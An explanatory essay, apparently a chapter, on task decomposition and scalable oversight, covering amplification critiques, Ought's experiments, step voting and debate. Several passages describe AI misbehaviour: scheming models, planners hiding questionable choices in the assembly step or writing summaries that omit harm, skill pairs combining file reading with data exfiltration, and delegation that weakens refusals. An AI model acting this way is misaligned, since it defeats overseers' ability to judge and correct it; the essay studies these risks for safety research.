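Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, set out his doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), published with Christiano's replies. His general complaint was that he could not find a concrete version of the scheme in which all its assumptions held at once.

In one example, about ability, he asked how agents who understood arithmetic could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano replied that this was a disagreement about facts, which he hoped experiments would settle. Christiano's scheme starts from people who know far more than arithmetic, but the same doubt applies to them. It is hard to say whether a tree of educated people who had never heard of calculus, each working for fifteen minutes, would have invented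 calculus.

Someone who works on a problem for ten years learns which approaches tend to fail and what a promising result looks like. A contributor with fifteen minutes has only what other people wrote down, and some skills are very hard to write down. For example, an ultrasound technician may see that a scan looks wrong well before she can explain why. If a diagnosis relies on her judgement, replacing it with questions such as "is the edge smooth?" and "is the area dark?" may miss what she noticed.

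A defender of factored cognition can reply that nobody has to write the skill down. The manager could compare the technician's past judgements with the diagnoses that followed, and then accept her judgement as a single subtask. This works well where many past cases have known outcomes, but it doesn't help with a new kind of judgement that has no record yet.

Insight can also depend on seeing everything at once. A model that summarises a novel one passage at a time can miss a slow build-up of resentment. The usual response is to give each subtask more context, which helped when Wu and colleagues added the question to every subtask. But someone first has to know what to ask, and a reader who doesn't suspect the resentment won't tell the people reading each chapter to look for it.

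Yudkowsky also argued that a group of aligned agents need not behave in an aligned way. Christiano answered that he was optimistic for a different reason, which was that nothing in the arrangement would push towards misaligned behaviour. Yudkowsky's third objection was that an exact imitation of a person would be harder to build than a superintelligence, and that any imperfection would soon bring back the problems of reinforcement learning. Christiano said that he did not need exact copies, because he was counting on a strong overseer to catch the differences and on training methods aimed at a model's worst behaviour. Relying on a strong overseer makes factored cognition more important to his plan, since the overseer is supposed to become strong by delegating subtasks.

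### Choosing where to cut

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, attacked the comparison with organisations in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), a post he called uncharitable. He described HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves, as an infinite bureaucracy. He disputed its defenders' claim that it would avoid the failings of real bureaucracies because everyone in it is trying to help, arguing that most real bureaucrats are already decent people trying to help. He blamed those failings on the scarcity of coordination and of good interfaces, the agreed boundaries that let one group work without knowing what another is doing.

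Christiano and colleagues had already partly replied in 2018 by arguing that a team of copies can succeed even if it is very inefficient. But tolerating inefficiency doesn't create interfaces between the parts of a task. The landing-gear engineer can work separately because aircraft designers have spent decades finding out which numbers she needs. Someone dividing a new kind of problem has no such history to draw on and has to guess where the boundaries lie. Finding them may take most of the understanding needed to solve the problem.

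Wen and colleagues' repair study gives this objection some support, because programmers could not tell by looking which of two splits would be easier to repair. But GPT-4 usually could, after seeing a few examples from timed repairs. So people who are bad at choosing splits can still produce data that helps a model learn to choose better ones.

That data came from puzzles with hidden tests, and research has no equivalent tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts steering a body of research among the tasks that people judge badly. Steering involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Those decisions divide the problem into parts, and it may take years to find out whether the division was a good one.

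### Ought's experiments

Ought tried to test the hypothesis on people with a relay programming experiment. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and saw only the code and notes that earlier programmers had left. If short contributions add up, a chain of programmers should eventually get about as far as one working alone. Wentworth cited the experiment's poor results as evidence against splitting problems in general.

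However, a relay tests only part of the idea. Each programmer inherited the whole unfinished program and had to spend some of those ten minutes working out what it did. Programmers might do better in a tree where each receives one small, self-contained function, if someone can specify the functions. The poor results are therefore better evidence of how much time is lost in handing over context than of whether the problems had separable parts.

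*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), also from Ought, is closer to oversight because the participants judged work instead of producing it. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and judged whether it was valid. The researchers hoped that an argument for a false claim would contain at least one step that looked wrong on its own.

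Participants exposed some false claims this way. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of a few steps. It expected better results from larger arguments, evidence other than direct quotations, and different instructions to participants. The disagreement is still discouraging, because a film review is short and needs no special knowledge. Even small steps were hard to judge. For example, "the ending has to be seen to be believed" could be praise or mockery, and only the rest of the review would show which.

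In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), language models did the subtasks, while people worked on how to split the task. A researcher wrote a program that broke a question about a scientific paper into many calls to a language model. The researcher ran it on examples and checked the record of calls to find the step where a wrong answer began. They then improved that step, for instance by splitting it further or giving the model more context, and ran the program again.

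| Task | Less divided baseline | After iterated decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a clinical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess how well participants kept to a medical treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Reppert and colleagues suggested that an automated version could keep AI systems understandable and safe as their tasks become more complex. The models' accuracy improved greatly, but nobody measured whether an overseer who lacked the answers became better at spotting mistakes. We also can't attribute the whole improvement to splitting, because the researchers changed the context and the prompts too. The record of calls may be more useful to an overseer than the accuracy gains, because it lets a reader trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it.

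Ought's experiments neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. They revealed difficulties with context and disagreement, even on fairly easy material, but each tested only one way of organizing the work.

### Parts that stay fuzzy

Participants disagreed about film reviews partly because "valid" had no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem in a much harder task, deciding whether a new AI model is safe to deploy. They imagine AI agents doing most of the alignment research on their own successors. The research ends with an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

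Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts reliably agree on whether a proof is right, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. Fuzziness alone does little harm. For example, people easily recognise a bus in a picture, even though they find it hard to say exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because asking more people may only repeat the mistake.

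Splitting a hard task can leave some of the difficulty in the parts. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive people so that they can study deception, and a reviewer has to decide what an experiment on it shows about a much larger model. She can have someone confirm that the code ran and that the statistics are correct. But she also has to judge how relevant the experiment is to the larger model, and experts may disagree about that however finely she divides the rest. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the 2018 proposals for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that a single person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly.

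Subtasks that look well defined can also be fuzzy. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to describe what happened. Each choice affects how much the result shows, and a reviewer who checks only that the tests ran correctly will not evaluate any of these choices.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a task still helps as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more often than the main task. They leave open how often that holds in alignment research.

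That condition is probably too weak when the verdict depends on every part. Suppose the reviewer would be right 70% of the time if she judged the whole question directly. She instead splits it into three parts and must get all of them right, with independent errors. If she is right about each part 85% of the time, every part is easier than the whole, but she gets all three right only 61% of the time. To match her direct judgement, she needs to be right nearly 89% of the time on each of three parts, or 93% on each of five. So a small improvement on each subtask may not be enough, and finer splits need larger improvements.

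In ordinary science, later results correct a good deal of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that it could fail badly in alignment, because people might deploy a dangerous model before they discovered the mistake. The clinic is safer because, if the manager misjudges a fuzzy part of the budget, the bank balance will eventually show the error and the clinic will probably survive.

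Research by AI agents may also contain errors that human reviewers are bad at finding. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents also make strange mistakes, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Some of their arguments might depend on concepts that people lack, or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers would then face the same problem as with the technician's unexplained skill, but on a much larger scale and without a long record of confirmed diagnoses like hers.

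Institutions could try to improve the judges as well as the questions. They could select and train reviewers more carefully, or require agents to point out the important decisions in their work. They could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give their views separately and revise them after seeing the group's responses. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to fall short because they can't remove the limits of human judgement. To measure how much splitting tasks helps, they propose testing non-experts on tasks that experts can judge, as in sandwiching, or on research problems solved after a model's training cutoff.

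### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

Eight years after his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight with Irving for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference in August 2026. gustaf (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, published the discussion in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

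Irving disagrees despite his doubts about current methods. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that supervision could change suddenly once models pass human level, because people will no longer understand what the models are doing. He said that no current method definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove scalable oversight would work even in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligence. His organisation hopes to find such proofs and to design small experiments that reproduce the obstacles before they appear in frontier models.

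He also doubts that current experiments reveal much about the obstacles. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points, he said, whereas models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns. In a forum comment, Irving added that later oversight experiments had been too small or weak to detect obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can locate the flaw. If he is right, a successful test of task decomposition on today's models may only mean that the task was too short to expose these obstacles.

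If a task can't be split, developers can train a model on a substitute task that overseers can check and hope that the good behaviour carries over. For instance, they might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then design good new ones. Irving trusts this approach less than many people at the AI companies do. He recalled that the model in DeepMind's Sparrow project, from around 2022, was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. 80,000 Hours' interviewer objected that newer models generalise better. Irving accepted that this may be true but did not want to rely on it.

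### Specialists who rule answers out

Some tasks are hard to split because no single overseer understands enough of them, although several specialists each understand a little. Yin and colleagues keep the task whole and divide the supervision by expertise: a randomly chosen specialist confirms or rejects the one option in their own field.

Their formula for a model's accuracy follows from simple reasoning about the rejections. The model can avoid the rejected option in two ways: by choosing the correct option, or by choosing a different wrong one. If there are K options and the model's accuracy is A, it avoids the rejected option in a share q of cases:

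q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

With four options, a wrong answer has a two-in-three chance of escaping the rejection. At 70% accuracy, q is therefore 70% plus two-thirds of 30%, or 90%. Rearranging the formula lets us calculate accuracy from q.

The specialists must be chosen at random for this to work. If cardiologists chose patients whose hearts were obviously healthy, the rejected options would be ones any model would avoid, and the model would look better than it is. Random assignment makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one rejected.

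Rejections are weak evidence, so the method needs many of them. Matching the precision of n known answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. At an accuracy of 70%, ten options require 12.4 rejections for each known answer, over three times as many as four options do. Confirmations also help. If 1,000 diagnoses with four possible causes go to random specialists, about 250 will receive a confirmation and 750 a rejection. Weighting the two groups by their precision, as Yin and colleagues propose, gives an estimate about as precise as one from 444 known answers.

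The method is sensitive to specialists' mistakes. If 5% of the rejections wrongly rule out the correct answer, the model's estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. The drop is this large because, with four options, the formula triples every change in q. Yin and colleagues tested their approach on financial and medical benchmarks, where a sector analyst or a specialised doctor can plausibly be confident about one option. But no single specialist could safely reject a disease that affects several organs.

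This approach doesn't require finding natural boundaries in the model's reasoning, because medicine is already divided into specialties. But it gives much less information about any one case. An estimate that a model is right 70% of the time can guide its training or help a hospital choose between models, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient's diagnosis is correct.

### The cost of judging many small parts

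Even when a weaker overseer can judge each part of a task, judging every part can take longer than doing the whole task. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with novels, a subtask took about a quarter of an hour, and an average book produced more than 220 of them. Checking them all would take roughly 50 hours, about four times as long as reading and summarising the whole book. The method saved time because labellers judged only a sample of subtasks and the model generalised from it. Sampling is fine for training, but an overseer who needs to check a particular summary may do better to read the book.

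Part of the extra work comes from reading the same material several times. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) analyses this for annotation, in which people label text, and recommends splitting a task only when the parts together take less mental work than the whole. Splitting usually makes each choice simpler. A form with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers, while a single question has two. But if all ten questions concern the clinic's 12-page lease, ten reviewers would read 120 pages between them. For some annotators, the extra reading can outweigh the effort saved by simpler choices. One reviewer could answer all ten after a single reading, but she would then need to understand most of the lease, which the split was meant to avoid.

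People already intervene often in the AI agents that companies use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A reviewer can probably follow ten steps without help, but an agent that works for days may take thousands. Judging each one would use up the time the agent was meant to save.

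An overseer therefore has to choose which parts to look at. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends explicit rules for when an agent should stop and ask a person. The rules should balance the burden of an interruption against the risk of an irreversible mistake. Such choices can matter more than the agent's quality. In another result cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in unaided accuracy. But to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

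Shi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from recent experiments on combining people with models. They report that the main limit was deciding which cases to send to people and how to assist them, and that raw human accuracy mattered less. They also warn that subtasks can lose context or leave too much unspecified, and that nobody yet knows which tasks split usefully. A decomposer can thus waste the overseer's attention by producing too many parts, or parts she can't judge without going back to the whole.

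Bowkis and colleagues expect that when AI models produce more research than people can read, reviewers will hurry and miss more errors. They suggest asking an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. Reviewers would have far less to check, but the second agent might predict a mistaken conclusion as easily as a sound one, so people would still have to judge whether the condensed research was true.

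## If every part is right, can the whole still be wrong?

The whole can still be wrong because recomposition, the step that combines the results of subtasks, can fail in three ways. Small chances of error add up when a task has many steps. A planner can combine harmless parts into a harmful whole. And an overseer can approve many parts because of the same mistaken belief, in which case all those approvals provide little more evidence than one. Repeating the work and comparing the answers helps with accumulating errors, but it doesn't correct a bad plan or a mistaken belief that affects every repetition.

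### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. At a million steps, the chance is effectively zero.

The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent. Across 100 such tasks, 99% reliability per step means 100 wrong steps out of 10,000. If all the wrong steps fall in one task, the other 99 tasks succeed, but if one falls in each task, none succeed. So 99% reliability per step is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99%.

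Errors in real systems tend to depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives the example of working out sales tax, where putting a transaction in the wrong category can also lead to the wrong choice of country, tax rate or exemption. The true success rate can be higher than the estimate that assumes independent errors, when errors cluster on the same hard cases, or lower, when handing work from one step to the next introduces new errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures the clustering with a "stickiness ratio", the chance of an error straight after a wrong step divided by the chance of one after a correct step. The ratio would be 1 if errors were independent.

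### Voting on each step

The standard defence against random errors is to do each step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep asking a model the same question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 2, for example, voting stops after "right, wrong, right, right", because the right answer leads by 3 votes to 1.

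To find out how well this works, take the least favourable case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival. Let p be the chance that any one vote is right. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is

pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ

Now swap every vote in that sequence. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is

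pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ

The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every win for the right answer has exactly one such mirror image, the odds that the right answer wins are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. As a probability, that is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task of s steps with a separate vote on each, the chance of getting every step right is this number raised to the power s. The table shows the results for p = 0.99.

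| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | All of 100 steps right | All of a million steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 99% |

Raising k, the required lead in votes, by one makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task can be about 99 times longer with the same overall chance of error. With k = 4, a step takes only just over four votes on average, because the first four nearly always agree.

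### A million moves

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant's AI lab, tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models that had to list all the moves themselves did well with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

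Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a short strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned its move and the new position, and both went into the next prompt.

The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, because a trial on 10,000 randomly selected steps suggested that it would be the cheapest proprietary model for the job. They set k at 3. They also discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, since both were signs of confusion. About one in ten answers over 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand short answers. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

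The puzzle itself is trivial for a computer program, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment is a test of whether errors have to accumulate, and it shows that they don't if a task meets certain conditions:

- People fixed the steps in advance. Nobody had to discover that the puzzle divides into single moves, or how to choose each one.
- Two answers either matched exactly or did not, so the system could count votes without any judgement.
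- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one at every step.
- Errors were largely independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice.

Even here, errors were not fully independent. Some steps went wrong far more often than the average rate would predict, and the worst, step 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. In many attempts at that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. Fortunately, it wrote the new position in two different ways, so the votes for this mistake were split between two wrong answers instead of counting toward one.

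A step on which the model is usually wrong would be much worse. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the chance of a right decision to 16%. One such step would limit the chance of completing the whole million-step task to 16%, however reliable the other steps were. Asking more people likewise makes a wrong decision more likely if most of them share a misunderstanding.

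Voting also works best with very small steps, because two long answers are seldom identical. If each step is 99% reliable and a million-step task must have a 90% chance of success, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that giving each call 100 moves instead of one would roughly double the cost. Giving each call 1,000 moves would multiply it by more than 10,000.

In a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues let the model choose the steps too. They used some model calls to generate ways of splitting a problem into two simpler ones, each with a rule for combining the answers, and further calls to choose among these proposals by vote. The process repeated up to five levels deep. As the number of votes rose, accuracy reached 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers. So voting can also select a decomposition, at least in arithmetic, where a bad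 split leads to a plainly wrong answer. They leave open whether some important tasks have no such split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

### Too many tables

Better execution cannot fix a plan that combines its parts badly. Mai and colleagues, who proposed the planner that learns from a human-level model's scores, give the example of an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The planner produces three small functions. One asks a person which restaurants they like, one finds a restaurant everybody likes, and one books a table. A reviewer would approve each function.

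In the good version of the plan, the agent asks everyone, finds a restaurant that suits the whole group and books one table. In the bad version, it goes through the friends one at a time, booking a table at every restaurant each person likes, and only then looks for one that suits everybody. Six friends with three favourites each would end up with 18 reservations. Both plans use the same functions and differ only in how they order and repeat them. A program that checked whether the group had a table somewhere they all liked would pass the bad plan, because one of the 18 reservations is at such a restaurant.

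Mai and colleagues hope that a planner trained on approved parts will still avoid such plans. This is the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis. They suggest that the planner will learn the intention behind the approvals, such as not inconveniencing restaurants, and apply it when combining the parts. They compare this to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed judgements but behaves better than those judgements alone would explain.

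The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in weak-to-strong experiments the weak model judges, with some errors, the same kind of answer that the strong model later has to give. The planner would have to generalize from judgements of parts to whole plans, which nobody has judged for alignment. Mai and colleagues cite a finding that weak-to-strong generalization depends on training examples that contain both easy and hard patterns. They also note that such methods assume the weak supervisor can give useful feedback on at least some examples. In their design, the only feedback on how the parts fit together is the verifier's check that the result is correct.

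### Has anyone measured it?

No published study appears to have measured part-to-complete generalization since Mai and colleagues named it in 2025. They suggested a sandwiching experiment in which non-experts give feedback on the parts of risky specialist tasks and the researchers then evaluate the complete solutions. The nearest thing to a positive result comes from an older OpenAI model, which was trained only on the opening sections of novels but summarised whole books about as well as models trained at every level. That result concerned skill, however, and many of the model's errors appeared where summaries were joined.

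Several studies from 2026 measure something related, namely how often parts that pass a check on their own fail when combined.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a formal model to prove that safe agents can form an unsafe system. One agent has ability A, another has ability B, and a forbidden outcome requires both, so only the pair can reach it. Spera describes the counterexample as intentionally minimal and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about the effect. The proof rules out any general guarantee that safe parts make a safe whole, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

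Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for this problem among "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 passed an individual safety check, which makes 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scan flagged 22% of the pairs for a dangerous combination of abilities, such as one skill that could read private files and another that could send data over the internet. The scan was deliberately oversensitive. From a human audit of a sample of 200 flagged combinations, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks, which would mean roughly 4% of all pairs.

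A risky pair does nothing until a model uses it. Given one set of risky pairs and a direct request to download a harmful program, Claude Haiku 4.5 started to comply in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when they had no skills installed. The 4% therefore estimates how often the opportunity for harm arises, and whether harm follows depends on the model that combines the parts. That is a reason to study how the planner behaves, as Mai and colleagues recommend, and not just the list of parts.

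Correctness can be lost in the same way as safety. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language with software that can prove code meets its specification. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models' specifications passed more than 58% of the time. On chains of two to five functions that used one another's results, the best model reached 2%, even with eight attempts per program. The two figures come from different collections of programs, and newer models may do much better. Still, the gap is far too wide to be explained by a few accumulating errors. A model that succeeds on 58% of independent functions should complete a chain of five about 7% of the time on its first attempt. The models' specifications could be good enough for a function on its own but too weak for the next function to rely on.

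Splitting work between models can also weaken their refusals. In *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), six models each delegated harmful tasks to another copy of themselves. Full compliance rose for four of them and fell for the other two, including Claude.

None of these studies trained a planner on judgements about its parts, so they can't confirm or refute the hypothesis. But they make it unsafe to assume it holds by default.

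### Three untested remedies

Mai and colleagues propose three ways to make good parts more likely to produce a good whole, but their paper reports no tests of them.

One option is to allow only certain forms of plan, such as a simple sequence or a tree. In the restaurant example, the bad plan loops through each person and, for each of them, through every favourite, so banning nested loops would rule it out. But a planner could easily get around this ban by collecting everyone's favourites in one list and booking every restaurant on it. A limit of one booking would work better, though somebody has to foresee the problem to set it. Restrictions on form are most useful where people already know which actions are dangerous, and stricter ones will also exclude some good plans.

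Another is to balance the difficulty of the subtasks, so that the important decisions aren't all in how the parts are combined. The three restaurant functions are too simple for this. A larger subtask, "choose one restaurant for the group and reserve a table there", would have let the reviewer judge the important decision. But this remedy conflicts with the Towers of Hanoi result, where the smallest possible steps were the most reliable. Tiny steps were harmless there because people had written the strategy that connected them, whereas if the planner writes the strategy, tiny steps leave the reviewer with nothing important to judge.

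The remaining proposal is to have the human-level model judge a summary of the complete solution. Its advantage over the other two is that the judge considers the solution as a whole. "The agent made 18 reservations and then chose a restaurant" would alarm anyone. But an equally accurate summary might read "the agent asked everyone for their preferences, booked a table and identified a restaurant that suits the group". Mai and colleagues accept that judgements of summaries will be imperfect and hope that the planner will still learn from them what people want. They do not specify who writes the summary, and a lot depends on this. If the planner writes it and is rewarded for a good verdict, it has an incentive to leave out the other 17 reservations. A plain log of the agent's actions in a trial run would be harder to manipulate, and for a task of this size it would be short enough to read.

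### Ten findings and one assumption

Sometimes the parts are sound and fit together, but the overseer draws too strong a conclusion from them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises this problem for the safety assessments described in the previous section, which combine many studies into one estimate of the risk that the next model is scheming.

Suppose the assessors begin with even odds that the model is safe rather than scheming, and ten studies each double the odds that it is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to 0.1%. If all ten depend entirely on the same assumption, together they provide no more evidence than one study. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33%. Each study may be correct on its own, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

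The example in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is a set of ten papers that all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Most real cases lie between fully independent errors and fully shared ones, and even a small chance of a shared error can greatly weaken the evidence. If a safe model passes every test and a scheming one has an independent 50% chance of passing each, every pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory behind all the tests is wrong, in which case every model passes. A scheming model then passes all ten tests with a probability of 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10.1%, so ten passes multiply the odds by about 9.9 instead of 1,024.

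More tests of the same kind would barely help, since even a thousand could not raise the factor above 10. Reducing the doubt about the theory from 10% to 5% would nearly double the factor, to 19.6. An overseer with limited time would therefore do better to examine the shared assumption than to check an eleventh test, and a helpful decomposer would make that assumption a separate subtask.

It is hard to know what the studies have in common. Bowkis and colleagues name three kinds of overlap: the agents may have the same weights, training data and reward model, the human reviewers may have the same biases, and the research may use the same methods and concepts. Some overlaps are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others are hidden, and comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal them. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and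 records how each lands and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

The links can also change without warning. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't adequately address this problem, because they rely on the parts being straightforward to combine. If a conclusion follows logically from five premises, and a judge correctly confirms all five, the conclusion is true. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, so the judge could estimate each one correctly and still get the overall estimate badly wrong.

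### Ways to account for shared mistakes

One existing tool is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links each claim to the claims it depends on and attaches probabilities to the links. Specialists in safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to use, have proposed it for mapping how evidence overlaps. The calculation with ten tests and one theory is a very small network of this kind. A network works well for known dependencies, but it can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

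Assessors could also rely on fewer studies, since ten studies have far fewer possible connections than a thousand. The plan in the previous section to replace a large body of research with a few new studies has the same aim. But if an AI agent selects the ten studies, the assessors have to trust its choice, and a poor selection could hide the evidence that matters most.

Bowkis and colleagues' remaining suggestions are directions for research, and the paper reports no results from them. They propose testing whether agents can accurately predict sets of related events, such as outcomes that share a cause. They also suggest developing oversight methods that model the dependencies, and testing these methods on non-experts who face tasks with complicated links between the parts. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team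 would try to find them with an agent's help.

### Do errors gather in the joins?

Training could make these problems worse if people judge the parts but not how they fit together. Rewarding a decomposer for approved parts strongly encourages it to remove errors within the parts, but gives it much less incentive to remove errors in how they fit together.

Two effects are possible, and the first can occur without the joins getting worse. Suppose a model's plans contain ten errors in the parts and ten in the joins between them, and training removes the errors that people notice, nine in the parts and one in the joins. That leaves one error in the parts and nine in the joins. The plans have improved overall, but the share of errors in the joins has risen from half to 90%. An overseer who finds almost nothing wrong with the parts may then trust the whole too much.

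The second effect is that errors would actually move into the joins between subtasks. A judge may lower the score if the planner makes the clinic's Christmas shifts a subtask, but no judge sees the decision if the planner settles them while assembling the rota. Training would therefore favour moving questionable choices into the assembly step.

Mai and colleagues argue that checking every part makes gaming harder, but this holds only for mistakes that would show up in at least one part. In their restaurant example, every part passes even though the whole is wrong.

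Some evidence bears on separate steps of this worry. The 2024 study of RLHF found that training on approval can produce errors that evaluators miss. Planning and assembly are also error-prone without such training. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that agents that search for information and write up the results make relatively few errors when retrieving material, and many more when making decisions and finalising the answer. Of the runs that ended with a correct answer, 36.9% contained errors along the way.

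Errors in the plan are also hard to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a 2026 benchmark for diagnosing why teams of AI agents fail, the failures in two hand-built systems were concentrated in the early steps, where a central agent plans and assigns the work. For one of those systems, Magentic-One, attempts to identify the faulty step succeeded in 8% of cases when the fault came early and in 52% when it came late. A bad split of the work may do no visible damage until much later. *Locating Hidden Failures* calls a failure "silent" if the unsuccessful run ends on a step that is correct in itself, so an overseer who inspects only the end sees no sign of trouble.

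It is still a conjecture that training a model to win approval for each part shifts errors from the parts to the way they are combined. Testing this would require counting both kinds of error before and after training, and no published experiment appears to have done so.

An overseer could add subtasks that check whether the parts agree with each other, such as whether the payroll matches the opening hours. But she can't check every combination, since even twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Checking only pairs would miss some mistakes, because they appear only when three or more parts are compared, as with the two coins and whether they match. Someone therefore has to choose which combinations she sees. If the decomposer chooses and its reward depends on her approval, the reward favors showing her the combinations that agree.

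## How does decomposition relate to debate?

In debate, an opponent chooses which parts of the work the overseer checks. Two AI models take turns making short statements for and against an answer, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. Only one model can win, so the model arguing against the clinic's budget has an incentive to point out the two rows that contradict each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the same year that Christiano and Amodei published iterated amplification.

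In debate, two opponents decompose an argument by disputing it. The defender supports an answer with smaller claims, the attacker disputes one of them, and the defender has to support that claim in turn. The debaters set aside the rest of the argument and continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls debate closely related to factored cognition, because both end in pieces that a person can manage. The two methods differ in how many of those pieces the person has to check.

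### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about counting prime numbers. In a small version, two models, Alice and Bob, debate how many of the numbers from 1 to 1,024 are prime. The correct answer is 172. Halving the range ten times leaves single numbers, so the question forms a binary tree of depth 10. Full decomposition would check all 1,024 numbers and combine the results in 1,023 additions.

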